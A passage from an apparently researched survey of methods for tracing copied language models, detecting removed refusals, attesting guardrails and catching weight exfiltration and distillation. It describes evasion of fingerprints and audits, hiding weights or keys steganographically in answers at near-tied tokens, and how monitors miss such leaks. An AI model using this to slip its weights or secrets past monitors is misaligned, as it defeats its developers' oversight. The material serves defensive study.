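The last row uses a standard upper bound, P ≤ exp(−2(m − Mq)²/M), which also appears in the paper.

The more impressive-looking figures in the middle column hold only if an unrelated model's lucky hits are independent of one another. They may not be, because models that learned from similar text could tend to produce the same unusual phrases. The right-hand column avoids this problem because the owner made a separate random choice for every question. A careful accuser would use the right-hand column and ask a hundred questions instead of ten. A copy that still gives 77 percent of its planted answers would easily reach 60 out of 100.

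All these odds hold only if the owner is honest. A dishonest owner could record a rival model's answers and later present them as planted secrets. To prevent this, the owner can choose each answer by applying a cryptographic formula to the question and a secret key, which makes it practically impossible to pick question-and-answer pairs that fit someone else's model.

### Models with built-in owner checks

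Some of the same researchers have proposed building the owner's control into the model file. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for open-access, monetizable and loyal, describes a model that anyone can download and run but that works properly only with the owner's permission. For each question, the user would send the owner a short code computed from the question and get back a permission valid for that question alone. The model would answer almost as well as the original with a valid permission and badly without one.

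Anyone who has the program's file can delete a simple permission check, so the permission would have to be built into the model's calculations in such a way that removing it ruins the model. Cheng and colleagues prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because that attacker could reconstruct the model from the answers. They also prove that indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of program scrambling, would be enough if it could be applied to these models.

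The version they built, OML 1.0, drops the "loyal" part and uses planted fingerprints. Companies that host the model agree to report their usage and pay for it, and checkers put secret questions to public services to catch those that don't. According to lecture slides by Cheng (2025), also titled *OML*, this approach detects violations only after they happen, misses private use, and doesn't let the owner take the model back from a host that already has it. Encrypting all the weights would give stronger control but, by the slides' estimate, would take about a thousand times more computation.

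OML 1.0 could therefore help an owner collect fees from businesses that serve the public, but it would not stop anyone from removing a model's refusals and running it at home. The project began as a white paper for Sentient, a start-up that combines AI and cryptocurrency, which may explain why it focuses so heavily on payment.

### Comparing a suspect with unrelated models

Planting a fingerprint only works for models that the owner has not yet released. For the rest, an investigator has to rely on natural fingerprints. The simplest approach is to measure how often the suspect and the possible source agree, and check whether they agree more often than unrelated models would.

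Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspect model and its possible source the same short random prompts and compare only the first token of each answer. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue in the same way. The agreement μ is the share of prompts on which the two models produce the same token. They then measure the suspect's agreement with several control models, which resemble the possible source in purpose and ability but are certainly not the suspect's ancestors.

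Suppose a suspect agrees with the source on 450 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of ten control models on 380. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives

z = (0.45 − 0.38) / √(2 × 0.415 × 0.585 / 1000) ≈ 3.2,

where 0.415 is the average of the two. A lead this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 10,000. Nikolić and colleagues require a significant lead over every control model, and they tighten the thresholds to allow for the number of comparisons. The strictest threshold for ten controls is 0.005, so this suspect would count as a derivative.

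In tests on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, all with 4 billion weights or fewer, the method found 80 to 90 percent of the derivatives using 3,000 prompts per model, and 90 to 95 percent of the matches it reported were correct. When the suspected parent was named in advance, nearly all the matches were correct. Better prompt selection reduced the number of prompts needed to about 500.

Asking more questions found more derivatives but also produced a larger share of false accusations. More data normally improves a statistical test on both counts, but this test detects similarity, and some models are slightly similar for reasons other than copying, such as having learned from the same data. With enough prompts, even a slight similarity becomes statistically significant. The p-value accounts only for chance in the selection of prompts. The weight-based test by Zhu and colleagues does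 not have this weakness.

The test's accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of control models. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55 percent of the accusations were correct in a group of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10 percent in a more varied group that included medical and programming models. Two medical models may agree only because they are both medical, and general-purpose controls will not reveal this. Anyone who uses such a test as evidence should have to explain how they chose the controls.

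A model can also have more than one source, for example if someone merged several models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) handles this by looking for a candidate that is significantly more similar to the suspect than expected, setting it aside as a likely source, and repeating the test on the rest. The final list should include every true source with a probability that the investigator chooses in advance.

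### Searching for more revealing questions

Most random prompts reveal little about where a model came from, so testing with them is inefficient. Two newer methods search for questions that the original model answers distinctively.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, a method in which an investigator asks a model for a random word and adds a computer-optimised string of text after the request. The string makes the original model slightly more likely to choose one particular word than another. Unrelated models are unlikely to share such a slight preference. The string also makes all other words improbable, which helps the preference survive later changes to the model. About 300 such prompts give one yes-or-no result each, and the investigator counts how many of these results the suspect model reproduces. The threshold for a match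 comes from the scores of models known to be unrelated.

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five base models and 693 variants, of which 463 had been trained further and 230 compressed. From answers alone, it recognised between 81 and 98 percent of the true descendants, depending on the base model and the kind of change. It wrongly flagged at most 1.5 percent of the models that came from a different base. The descendants it missed had often lost much of their ability. The missed descendants of Mistral 7B, for example, scored about 20 percent lower than the original on standard tests. The investigator has to ask each question about 100 times to see which word the model prefers, which adds up to 30,000 queries per suspect model. These took 28 minutes on the team's own hardware, but that many queries would be conspicuous on a commercial service.

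Stemma, by Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, uses the original's mistakes. The name comes from the study of old manuscripts, in which scholars work out which text was copied from which by looking for inherited variants. The method starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge, and keeps 40 that meet three conditions:

- the original usually picks the same wrong answer, even when the options appear in a different order
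- it clearly prefers that answer to the others
- an unrelated model rarely picks it

The investigator asks the suspect model each question four times, with the options in different positions. The score is the share of the 160 replies that repeat the original's mistake.

In one example, a chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 selected questions, and an unrelated Qwen model matched it on 10. On 40 random questions the figures were 32 and 21, so selecting the questions made the difference much clearer.

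Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 public models from seven groups, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the unrelated pairs, Stemma recognised 87.8 percent of the related ones. Stemma recognised 93.5 percent in another test, which added role-play instructions, document searches and other features of real services. They also ran older methods on the same 56 models, and these did much worse than their original papers had reported.

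| Method | Descendants found in its authors' own tests | Found in the Stemma comparison | Same comparison, chat-trained originals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić's agreement test | 80–90% | 19.4% | 32.7% |
| LLMPrint | 81–98% | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Stemma | 87.8% | 87.8% | 85.7% |

The last two columns use a false positive rate of 1 percent.

Much of the gap comes from how the models receive their questions. A chat model's software wraps each question in extra text, whereas a base model gets the bare question. Many pairs in the comparison mixed the two, and the older methods did hardly better than guessing when the original was a base model. When the team sent bare questions to every model, the best older method found 81.6 percent of the descendants and Stemma found 89.8 percent. Nikolić's test scored slightly higher than Stemma, 0.988 against 0.965, on one measure of how well a method ranks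 related pairs above unrelated ones. But an investigator can't choose how a commercial service wraps its questions, so the older methods' poor results in the mixed comparison are probably closer to what they would achieve in practice.

As with the weight tests, the best result comes from the team that designed the method. The 1 percent false positive rate is also less precise than it looks, since it amounts to only about seven of 672 pairs.

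Even if the false-positive rate is accurate, it is too high for a broad search. Suppose an investigator checks 1,000 services and 10 of them run a copy of the model. Stemma would find about 9 of the copies and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990 services, so more than half of the accusations would be false. The test is more useful when the investigator already has some reason to suspect a particular service or can follow up with a different kind of evidence. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the score as the only basis for an accusation.

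One of the 56 models was an abliterated version of Qwen3 1.7B, meaning that its refusals had been removed. This is the kind of copy that matters most here, but the overall figures do not show how often Stemma recognised it. Such a light edit should be among the easier ones to trace, as long as the questions are unrelated to refusals.

### Copiers who try to avoid detection

Most of these results come from models whose makers had no reason to hide anything. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) studied the case where a copier does have a reason to hide. They assumed that the copier has the weights and knows how the fingerprinting method works, but not what the secret questions are. The copier also has to keep the service good enough for paying customers.

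Nasery and co-authors tested ten recent black-box schemes, some using planted fingerprints and others natural ones. For eight of them, every fingerprint question failed to identify the copy. The failure rate was 94 percent for the ninth and 65 percent for the tenth, which marks the model's writing style statistically instead of using fixed answers. The copies remained useful to ordinary users. One of the eight was the scheme with 24,576 pairs, which Nasery and several of the same co-authors had published seven months earlier. They had designed it to withstand further training, merging and collusion, and it did, but having many pairs doesn't help if the copier can defeat them all in the same way.

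The paper calls on designers to plan for hostile copiers from the start. Hu and colleagues did test LLMPrint, which was not among the ten, against copiers who try to evade it. A copier who knew the exact prompts and word pairs could escape completely. One who knew the method and its settings but not the word pairs did much worse, and one who knew only the general idea hardly ever escaped. In a test of two existing filters for suspicious prompts, 81 percent of the questions got past one and 95 percent got past the other. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that LLMPrint would survive the attacks in Nasery's study, which were different.

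Zhang and colleagues did not test Stemma against evasion. They point out that a copier could change how the model answers MMLU questions in general, and suggest using several datasets or writing private questions. Private questions would presumably help with most of the natural tests, but they would make it harder for outsiders to check an accusation.

So a negative result means little when the suspect has a motive to hide. A positive result is still informative, because evading the test removes a real match and does not create a false one.

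### Weight copies and distilled models

Matching answers do not always mean that someone copied the weights, since a distilled model is meant to answer like the model it learned from.

The published tests provide little evidence about distillation, where a model is trained on another model's answers. The Stemma benchmark includes six distilled models, but each of them started from another model's weights. One is a Mistral 7B trained on answers from a DeepSeek model. The benchmark counts it as a relative of Mistral, so recognising it means finding the source of the weights. The benchmark does not measure whether the test would also connect the model to its DeepSeek teacher, or how it would classify a student that started from random weights. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that models with similar training data can cause false positives, and a distilled model is an extreme example of that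 similarity. A high score on either test therefore can't distinguish distillation from weight copying.

Planted pairs should do better, though this is an inference that none of these studies tested. A copier who distils a model asks it thousands of questions but is unlikely to ask the secret ones, so the student would probably not learn the planted answers. A suspect model that gives many of those answers probably derives from the original weights. Cheng accordingly lists distillation among the ways to weaken or remove a fingerprint.

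By contrast, a watermark can pass from a teacher model to its student, according to earlier studies that Nasery and colleagues cite. It is a slight statistical bias in the model's choice of words, present in many ordinary answers. An owner who used both methods could in principle tell distillation from copying, since the watermark without the secret answers would suggest distillation, and the secret answers would suggest copied weights.

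### How outsiders exposed Llama3-V

At the end of May 2024, two Stanford undergraduates and a third developer released Llama3-V, a model that can interpret images. Within days, people online noticed, without needing a statistical test, that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model by the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), the code and structure were very similar, with some variables renamed. Llama3-V also used the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, including special symbols that ModelBest had newly defined. A complaint on Hugging Face listed further matches in the design.

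These errors by the copiers showed only that the code was the same. The evidence about the model itself came from its answers. ModelBest's team had spent months scanning and labelling ancient characters from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, from China's Warring States period, and had trained its model to read them. Llama3-V could read them too, and it made the same mistakes. SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* reports that Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor on the team, said the data had never been public.

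The characters worked as an accidental fingerprint. Like a planted pair, they relied on information that no outsider had, and like Stemma's questions, they revealed shared errors. Two teams could independently learn to read an old script correctly, but they would be unlikely to misread the same characters. The answers alone would not have ruled out distillation, but together with the matching code and tokenizer, they made a copy of the weights the most likely explanation.

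The two students soon admitted the similarity, so nobody had to decide how strong the evidence was. The South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* reports that they called their architecture "very similar", apologised to the original authors and said that they had taken the model down. Llama3-V was also easy to investigate because its makers had published the code and advertised the model widely. If someone had run a stolen copy behind a paid service instead, they would have revealed neither the code nor the tokenizer, and ModelBest would have had only the bamboo slips as evidence.

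## Can a test show that a copy has lost its constraints?

A lineage test shows where a model came from but not how it behaves. An abliterated Llama 3.1 and a Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on medical questions can both closely match the original on such a test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that fingerprints are meant to stay the same when a model is fine-tuned, whereas a test for tampering has to detect such changes.

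Finding unconstrained copies therefore requires a separate test. If the investigator has the weights and a trusted original for comparison, current tests catch most models whose refusals were removed by a standard method. But they make too many errors to be used on their own to screen thousands of models, and examining the weights cannot show whether a filter is missing.

### A fingerprint made from refusals

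Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, base a lineage test on the refusals themselves. They run about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through a model and record the activations at the last token of each prompt. If h is the average for the harmful prompts in one layer and s the average for the harmless ones, the layer's refusal vector is

r = (h − s) / |h − s|.

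The fingerprint is the average of these vectors over the middle 90 percent of layers, rescaled to length 1. Two models are compared by the cosine similarity of their fingerprints.

The method correctly assigned all 76 derivatives in the main test to one of six model families. Compressed copies scored 0.97 or more against their originals, and merged models scored between 0.67 and 0.79. No pair among eight independently trained models scored above 0.04.

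Two models with their refusals removed by abliteration scored only 0.47 and 0.50. Abliteration computes much the same difference that the fingerprint measures, h − s, and then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. Some similarity remains, probably because the model still represents harmful and harmless topics differently even when it answers both. The scores are far above those of unrelated models, so the fingerprint can still identify the family, but the margin is smaller for copies without refusals, which are the ones that matter most.

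Xu and Sheng suggest that the drop could itself reveal tampering. If a model's weights match Llama's almost perfectly but its refusal fingerprint has weakened, someone may have removed its refusals. The weight comparison is necessary because other changes also weaken the fingerprint. A pruned Llama scored only about 0.3 against other Llama descendants, and some ordinary fine-tunes scored as low as 0.68 against their originals.

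Two stripped models are also too few to set a threshold. Judging by their names, both came from Llama 3, but the only Llama of that size among the paper's listed originals is Llama 3.1, so part of the drop may come from the difference between versions.

### Different ways to remove refusals

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested a wider range of stripped models. Messenger works at Google Cloud and built a scanner that uses pairs of similar prompts, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. It measures how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie inside the model:

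separation = (average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts) / typical spread within each group

The scanner can also check whether the direction that separates them is the same as in the original. The table compares these measurements with the share of 20 harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Separation | Similarity of direction to the original | Harmful requests answered |
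|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, official chat version | 5.67 | 1.00 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 3.33 | 0.45 | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B, official chat version | 4.66 | 1.00 | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | 4.54 | 0.84 | 100% |
| DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | largely unchanged | 97% |

The two abliterated models look different because their makers used different methods. The usual edit did not work properly on Gemma's architecture, so its maker used a different edit, which turned the direction slightly and left the separation almost intact. Neither measurement detects DarkIdol, which still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones internally but answers the harmful ones anyway. The change can be detected only from its answers.

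An official model can also look stripped. Messenger tested a chat version of Mistral 7B that nobody had tampered with, and it had a separation of just 1.39 and answered 95 percent of the harmful requests. A scan of one model can suggest that its refusals are weak, but showing that someone removed them requires a comparison with the original. Messenger also set the scanner's thresholds using 13 models and applied them to the fourteenth, repeating this for each model. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly.

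### Comparing a copy with a trusted original

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) combines measurements of activations and weights. The activation measurement takes the gap between the suspect model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts and divides it by the same gap in the original model. A ratio near 1 means the refusal mechanism is intact, and a ratio near 0 means it is gone.

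The weight measurement uses the fact that standard abliteration leaves a very simple pattern. If r is the refusal direction and W is a weight matrix, the edit replaces W with W − r rᵀW. The difference between the original and the edited matrix is then

ΔW = r (rᵀW).

Every column of this difference is a multiple of r, so the whole change lies along one direction. Fine-tuning usually spreads its changes over many. With σ₁ as the largest singular value of ΔW, the test calculates

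E = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …),

which is 1 for a pure one-direction edit and lower for a more complicated change. The measurement comes from Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, who found that the main directions of such a difference correspond to behaviour the model acquired in fine-tuning.

Hurtado tested the combination on 57 uncensored models and 37 harmless fine-tunes and merges. When the threshold came from other model families, the combination detected 90 percent of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged 11 percent of the harmless ones. The activation measurement alone detected 83 percent but flagged 27 percent of the harmless models. The weight measurement alone detected 72 percent and flagged 11 percent of the harmless models.

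This is the best direct evidence that fading refusals can work as a signal when paired with a comparison of weights. The error rates are rough because the sample is small. The true false positive rate may also be higher, because the sample contains no models whose makers had strengthened their refusals, and that kind of edit can also follow a single direction.

The audit fails if the copier chooses which model to declare as the original. Hurtado declared an abliterated model as the "original" of another abliterated model, and both measurements looked normal because the two models had lost the same thing. This worked in both cases tried and required no training. A copier with the weights and some computing power can also train a model to pass. Hurtado did this with a small Qwen model, which then gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts and lost little of its general knowledge.

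### Comparing answers

An investigator without the weights can still check whether a service answers like the official model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a statistical test for this. The investigator sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects about ten answers to each prompt from both, and counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same character or token. Apart from scaling, the distance between the two sources is

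D = (average match between two trusted answers) + (average match between two service answers) − 2 × (average match between a trusted and a service answer).

Suppose these averages are 12, 14 and 10 positions. Then D = 12 + 14 − 20 = 6, whereas two identical models would give about 0. To check whether chance could produce a D this large, the investigator shuffles the answers between the two sources many times and recalculates D each time.

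In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 services through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

These results don't show that the 11 services had lost their constraints, because the test also reacts to compression, watermarks and faulty settings. It could usually detect fine-tuning on harmless computer code, even though the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. A copy stripped of its constraints might well fail the test, but many harmless variants would too.

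Zhu, Ye and colleagues designed a later test that is harder for a dishonest service to notice because it uses ordinary user questions and asks each one only once. For each question, the investigator generates 100 answers with a trusted copy and ranks the service's answer among them by how unusual its words are. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test detected hidden instructions to ignore safety training, even when they affected only some of the answers. It also detected fine-tuning on harmful examples, but it flagged harmless fine-tuning too.

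The trusted copy has to run on the investigator's own machine, so outsiders can use this test only for models with published weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes further ways to evade these tests, including recognising test questions and mixing the official model's answers with another model's. The tests compare whole distributions of answers, as *DiFR* (2025) notes, so they do not show which model produced any particular answer.

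A difference in safety can also have causes other than the removal of constraints. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined three resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini to customers who may not have official access. Eleven of the 24 services they checked failed a fingerprint test, often because the answers looked like those of a cheaper model. Under one attack, all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash were less harmful than the official model, scoring about 0.67 for harmful answers compared with 0.90.

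The most direct method is to send harmful requests and count the refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that the original models it tested typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95 percent. With a gap that large, 20 questions would be plenty. In Messenger's figures the gap is often smaller, since the official Llama 3.1 already answered 57 percent of the harmful requests. The investigator therefore has to ask the original the same questions for comparison. Messenger also warns that a copier can train a model to refuse well-known test questions and answer others.

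### Why the weights reveal nothing about filters

A refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, so a service could run a model stripped of its refusal training behind a strict filter, pass a refusal test, and then switch the filter off for selected customers. A stolen copy, by contrast, keeps its refusal training but has no filter.

Removing a filter or monitor does not change the model's weights, so the model's hash, fingerprint and refusal vector stay the same. An outsider can learn whether the filter is present only by watching the whole system run or by getting proof from its operator.

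### Proof from authorised copies

Authorised operators can help by proving that their copies are intact. In the simplest method, the developer signs a hash of the weights with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the file is the one the developer released. Hurtado wants platforms to require signed hashes or hardware-backed records of a model's origin, so that a copier cannot name a false original. Signatures are routine for ordinary software, but basing tests for missing refusals on them is still a proposal.

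Any change to the weights file alters its hash, so users who compress or fine-tune models themselves would have no valid signature to show. A valid signature on the weights also does not prove that any filter is running.

Attestation can cover the filter. Phones and cloud services already use secure enclaves widely, as Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) note in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. Their prototype uses an Amazon enclave to prove that an AI agent's answer went through a particular filter:

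1. The enclave loads a public program that contains the filter, and the hardware records the program's hash.
2. The program passes the user's question to the agent and applies the filter.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the program's hash and a hash of the question and answer.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the program's hash with one computed from the public code.

The check detected every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the statement or the answer. Running in the enclave made responses about a third slower on average. The computer cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as a basic one.

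Jin and colleagues stress that this is not proof of safety. One of their filters caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, and a dishonest operator can study the public filter to find ways around it. The prototype also does not cover the weights, because the agent used GPT-5.1 over the internet. To show that a copy still has all its constraints, the signed statement would have to cover the weights, the filter and the monitoring together. Researchers have built parts of such a system, including "attestable audits", which prove that the model a user is talking to passed certain safety checks. Attesting all three together is not yet established practice.

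Even a complete attestation would describe only one running system. If an operator can access the decrypted weights outside the enclave, the attestation does not rule out a second, unfiltered instance. Cryptographic proofs that need no trusted hardware are possible in principle, but Gao and colleagues cite one from 2022 that took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image model.

### Screening thousands of services

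Most alarms can be false when stripped copies are rare, as in a broad search with Stemma. Suppose an investigator screens 10,000 services, 50 of which run stripped copies. A test with a 90 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false positive rate would flag 45 of those 50 and about 100 of the other 9,950, so more than two thirds of the alarms would be false. With a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, there would be about one false alarm.

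| Detection rate | False positive rate | Stripped copies found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 45 | about 1,095 | 4% |
| 90% | 1% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 45 | about 1 | 98% |
| 50% | 1% | 25 | about 100 | 20% |

The top row uses the rates that Hurtado measured on unfamiliar model families. The bottom row uses the rates from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), in which AI agents looked for harmful jobs on services that fine-tune models for customers. Zhang and colleagues measured false positive rates of 3 and 4.7 percent for two tests that compare answers, but those tests are meant to detect substituted models, not missing refusals.

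No published test of lost constraints comes close to showing a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low, researchers would need to test about 30,000 harmless models without a false alarm, and Hurtado had 37. Checking the flagged services again is more realistic. If a second test also had a 90 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would leave about 40 stripped copies and one false alarm. Tests that measure similar things would probably share some mistakes, so a weight audit followed by harmful test questions should work better than two weight audits. Hurtado also intends a flag to lead to a manual review, not an automatic ban.

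Model-sharing platforms are best placed to screen models because they already hold the files. Messenger's scan takes 10 to 40 seconds per model on a data-centre processor, so 100,000 models of the size tested would need at most about 1,100 hours, not counting downloads. Platforms could start with the most prolific accounts, since *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the top 5 percent of producers accounted for 60 percent of the uncensored models.

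Cloud companies could ask customers for attestations, and Xu and Sheng suggest that regulators could demand temporary access to the weights behind a suspicious service. Independent researchers can test any service that is open to the public.

None of these methods would detect a copy on a private computer, a stolen model that a criminal group uses only internally, or a service open only to trusted customers. They would also miss an unapproved instance inside the developer's own data centre, where a weight audit would find only the official weights.

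## Can copying be caught while the copy is being made or started?

A lineage test can only identify a copy that already exists. The developer could instead watch for copying as it happens, since it controls the network the weights would have to cross, the accounts its customers use and the machines its models run on. A fast bulk transfer of weights is the easiest to catch. AI companies have also detected large distillation campaigns, though often only after the copier had collected millions of answers. Computer scientists have ways to detect a second instance of a program, but nobody seems to have built such a check for a large language model.

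### Limiting how fast data can leave

The weights of a leading model are far larger than most of the data that needs to leave the machines running it. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave per second, can therefore slow the copying of weights while still letting most other traffic through. Sending one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about nine days at 10 megabits per second.

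| Outbound speed | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time if the thief first compresses it to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |

The last column is more realistic for a careful thief, because rounding 16-bit weights to four bits makes the file about four times smaller and leaves a usable model.

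Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4, along with a rule that a second person must approve access to the weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits "preliminary" and gives no figures for them. The company hopes to lower them until even an attacker who has broken deep into its systems would struggle to get the weights out before someone notices. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its monitoring. Eventually it may have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

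These protections are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and employees without access to the weights. Anthropic does not expect them to stop state hackers who target it specifically, or insiders who can request access. A bandwidth limit also can't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, or a partner from leaking a file it received legitimately, as happened to Mistral.

The limit has to cover the whole data centre. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and sends a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. At 10 megabits per second per server, the attacker could send out a terabyte in 80 seconds.

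But a limit on the whole data centre has to allow for the traffic customers generate. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, one of the volumes Rinberg's team considers, averages 93 megabits per second. An attacker who could disguise the weights as ordinary answers could therefore get a one-terabyte model out in about a day without exceeding the limit.

### Checking answers for weights hidden inside them

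Hiding a message in harmless-looking data is called steganography. Suppose a model could equally well continue a sentence with "big" or "large". A compromised server could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and an accomplice posing as a customer could read the bits. The text would look normal, so a filter that searches for long strings of numbers or odd wording would miss it.

Rinberg and colleagues propose to catch this by recomputing some of the answers. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the same weights, question and seed can work out which token the model should have picked. The check has three steps:

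1. A gateway outside the model's server records every question, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted machine draws a random sample of these records and recomputes the answers.
3. It flags tokens that an honest server would have been unlikely to produce, and the security team investigates.

Checking an answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it, because the trusted machine already has the full text and can process it in one pass instead of producing it token by token.

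However, honest servers don't always reproduce the expected token. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the server picks. In Rinberg's experiments, this could happen at about 2 percent of positions, and an attacker can hide data at those positions.

The amount is limited. If the checker would accept any of |A| tokens at some position, the attacker can hide at most

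log₂ |A| bits

there, which is nothing if only one token is acceptable and one bit if there are two. With two acceptable tokens at 2 percent of positions, the average is at most 0.02 bits per token.

Rinberg's team tested the method on answers to 500 real chat prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models, it limited an attacker to less than 0.5 percent of the information the answers could otherwise carry. At 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, an attacker could send out at most 5 gigabytes of stolen data daily. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

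The paper is inconsistent about its false positive rate, giving it as below 1 in 100 in the abstract and 1 in 10,000 in the main text. Because the classifier judges single tokens, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain a false alarm about 5 percent of the time at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and almost always at 1 in 100.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker cannot control the checking machine, alter the records, predict which answers the checker will sample or send data out some other way. These are strong assumptions, because someone who has taken over most of a company's systems might well break one of them.

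### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker can change so few tokens that no single answer looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore combine evidence from many answers. (Warr works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the Rinberg paper.) Their monitor first measures how often honest answers contain an unexpected token that a near-tie does not easily explain. It then keeps a running score, which starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

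new score = old score × (1 + λ(A − q))

A is 1 if the answer contains such a token and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of the honest rate, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts.

Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5, the highest value the method allows for that rate. An answer with an unexpected token multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. For honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to rise. If an attack puts unexpected tokens into half of the answers, a typical pair of answers multiplies the score by 5.5 × 0.5 = 2.75, and the score passes the alarm level of 200 after about 11 answers.

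The real monitor averages seven scores of this kind. Its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent if the traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set it up. A new mix of questions or a software update may require measuring the honest rate again.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models. When the attacker did not know the seeds, the monitor detected every simulated attack, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. An attacker who knew the seeds could confine the changes to near-ties and was much harder to catch.

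| Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks detected within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models produce more unexpected tokens when they run honestly, which makes an attack easier to hide. In the same tests, Rinberg's classifier missed every attack by someone without the seeds and raised alarms on nearly all the honest traffic. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rinberg's team had not specified how to turn judgements about tokens into an alarm, and Ortega-Fernandez's team chose to raise one at the first token classed as dangerous.

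The undetected attacks are too slow to steal a large model. At 0.030 bits per token, a terabyte of weights would need about 260 trillion tokens. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day (at roughly four bytes per token) would take almost three years to produce that many, even if the attacker controlled every answer.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets could still be leaked through a model's answers. A typical 256-bit decryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. A thief who had already copied the encrypted weights, which may be less closely guarded, could then use the key to unlock them. Developers who rely on encryption should therefore keep the key away from any software that writes answers.

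### How companies detect distillation

Distillation doesn't require a break-in, because the copier only has to ask the model questions and save the answers. The developer sees every question, but a single question usually looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which any business might send. Such a request becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same ability.

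That report, from February, accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The evidence was different in each case:

- DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in identical patterns with coordinated timing, and shared payment methods.
- Technical data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff.
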